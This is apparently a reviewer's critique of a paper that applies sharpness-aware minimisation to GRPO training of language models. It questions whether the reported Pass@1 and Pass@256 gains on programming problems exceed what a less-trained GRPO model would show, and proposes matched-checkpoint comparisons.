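This is a small step of gradient regularisation, and its size does not depend on the learning rate. The paper treats the step as negligible because $\rho$ is small, but ordinary updates in this kind of training are small too. Repeating a run with the exact starting parameters restored would show whether the step contributes to the gains.

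Since the rewards were exact, a more accurate reward model can't explain the gains. According to the paper's analysis, SAM subtracts a correction from the ordinary update and so slows the growth of answers that the model already prefers. A shorter or gentler run of ordinary GRPO would slow it too. In a test on programming problems, the original model scored 42.3% on Pass@1 and 91.5% on Pass@256, ordinary GRPO 56.7% and 85.6%, and the new method 54.5% and 89.6%. The new method lies between the other two on both measures, as a less trained GRPO model might. But if Pass@256 fell linearly as Pass@1 rose, ordinary GRPO would score about 86.5% on Pass@256 when its Pass@1 reached 54.5%, about three points below the new method. The real relationship may not be linear, so it would be better to compare the new method with an actual GRPO checkpoint at the same Pass@1.
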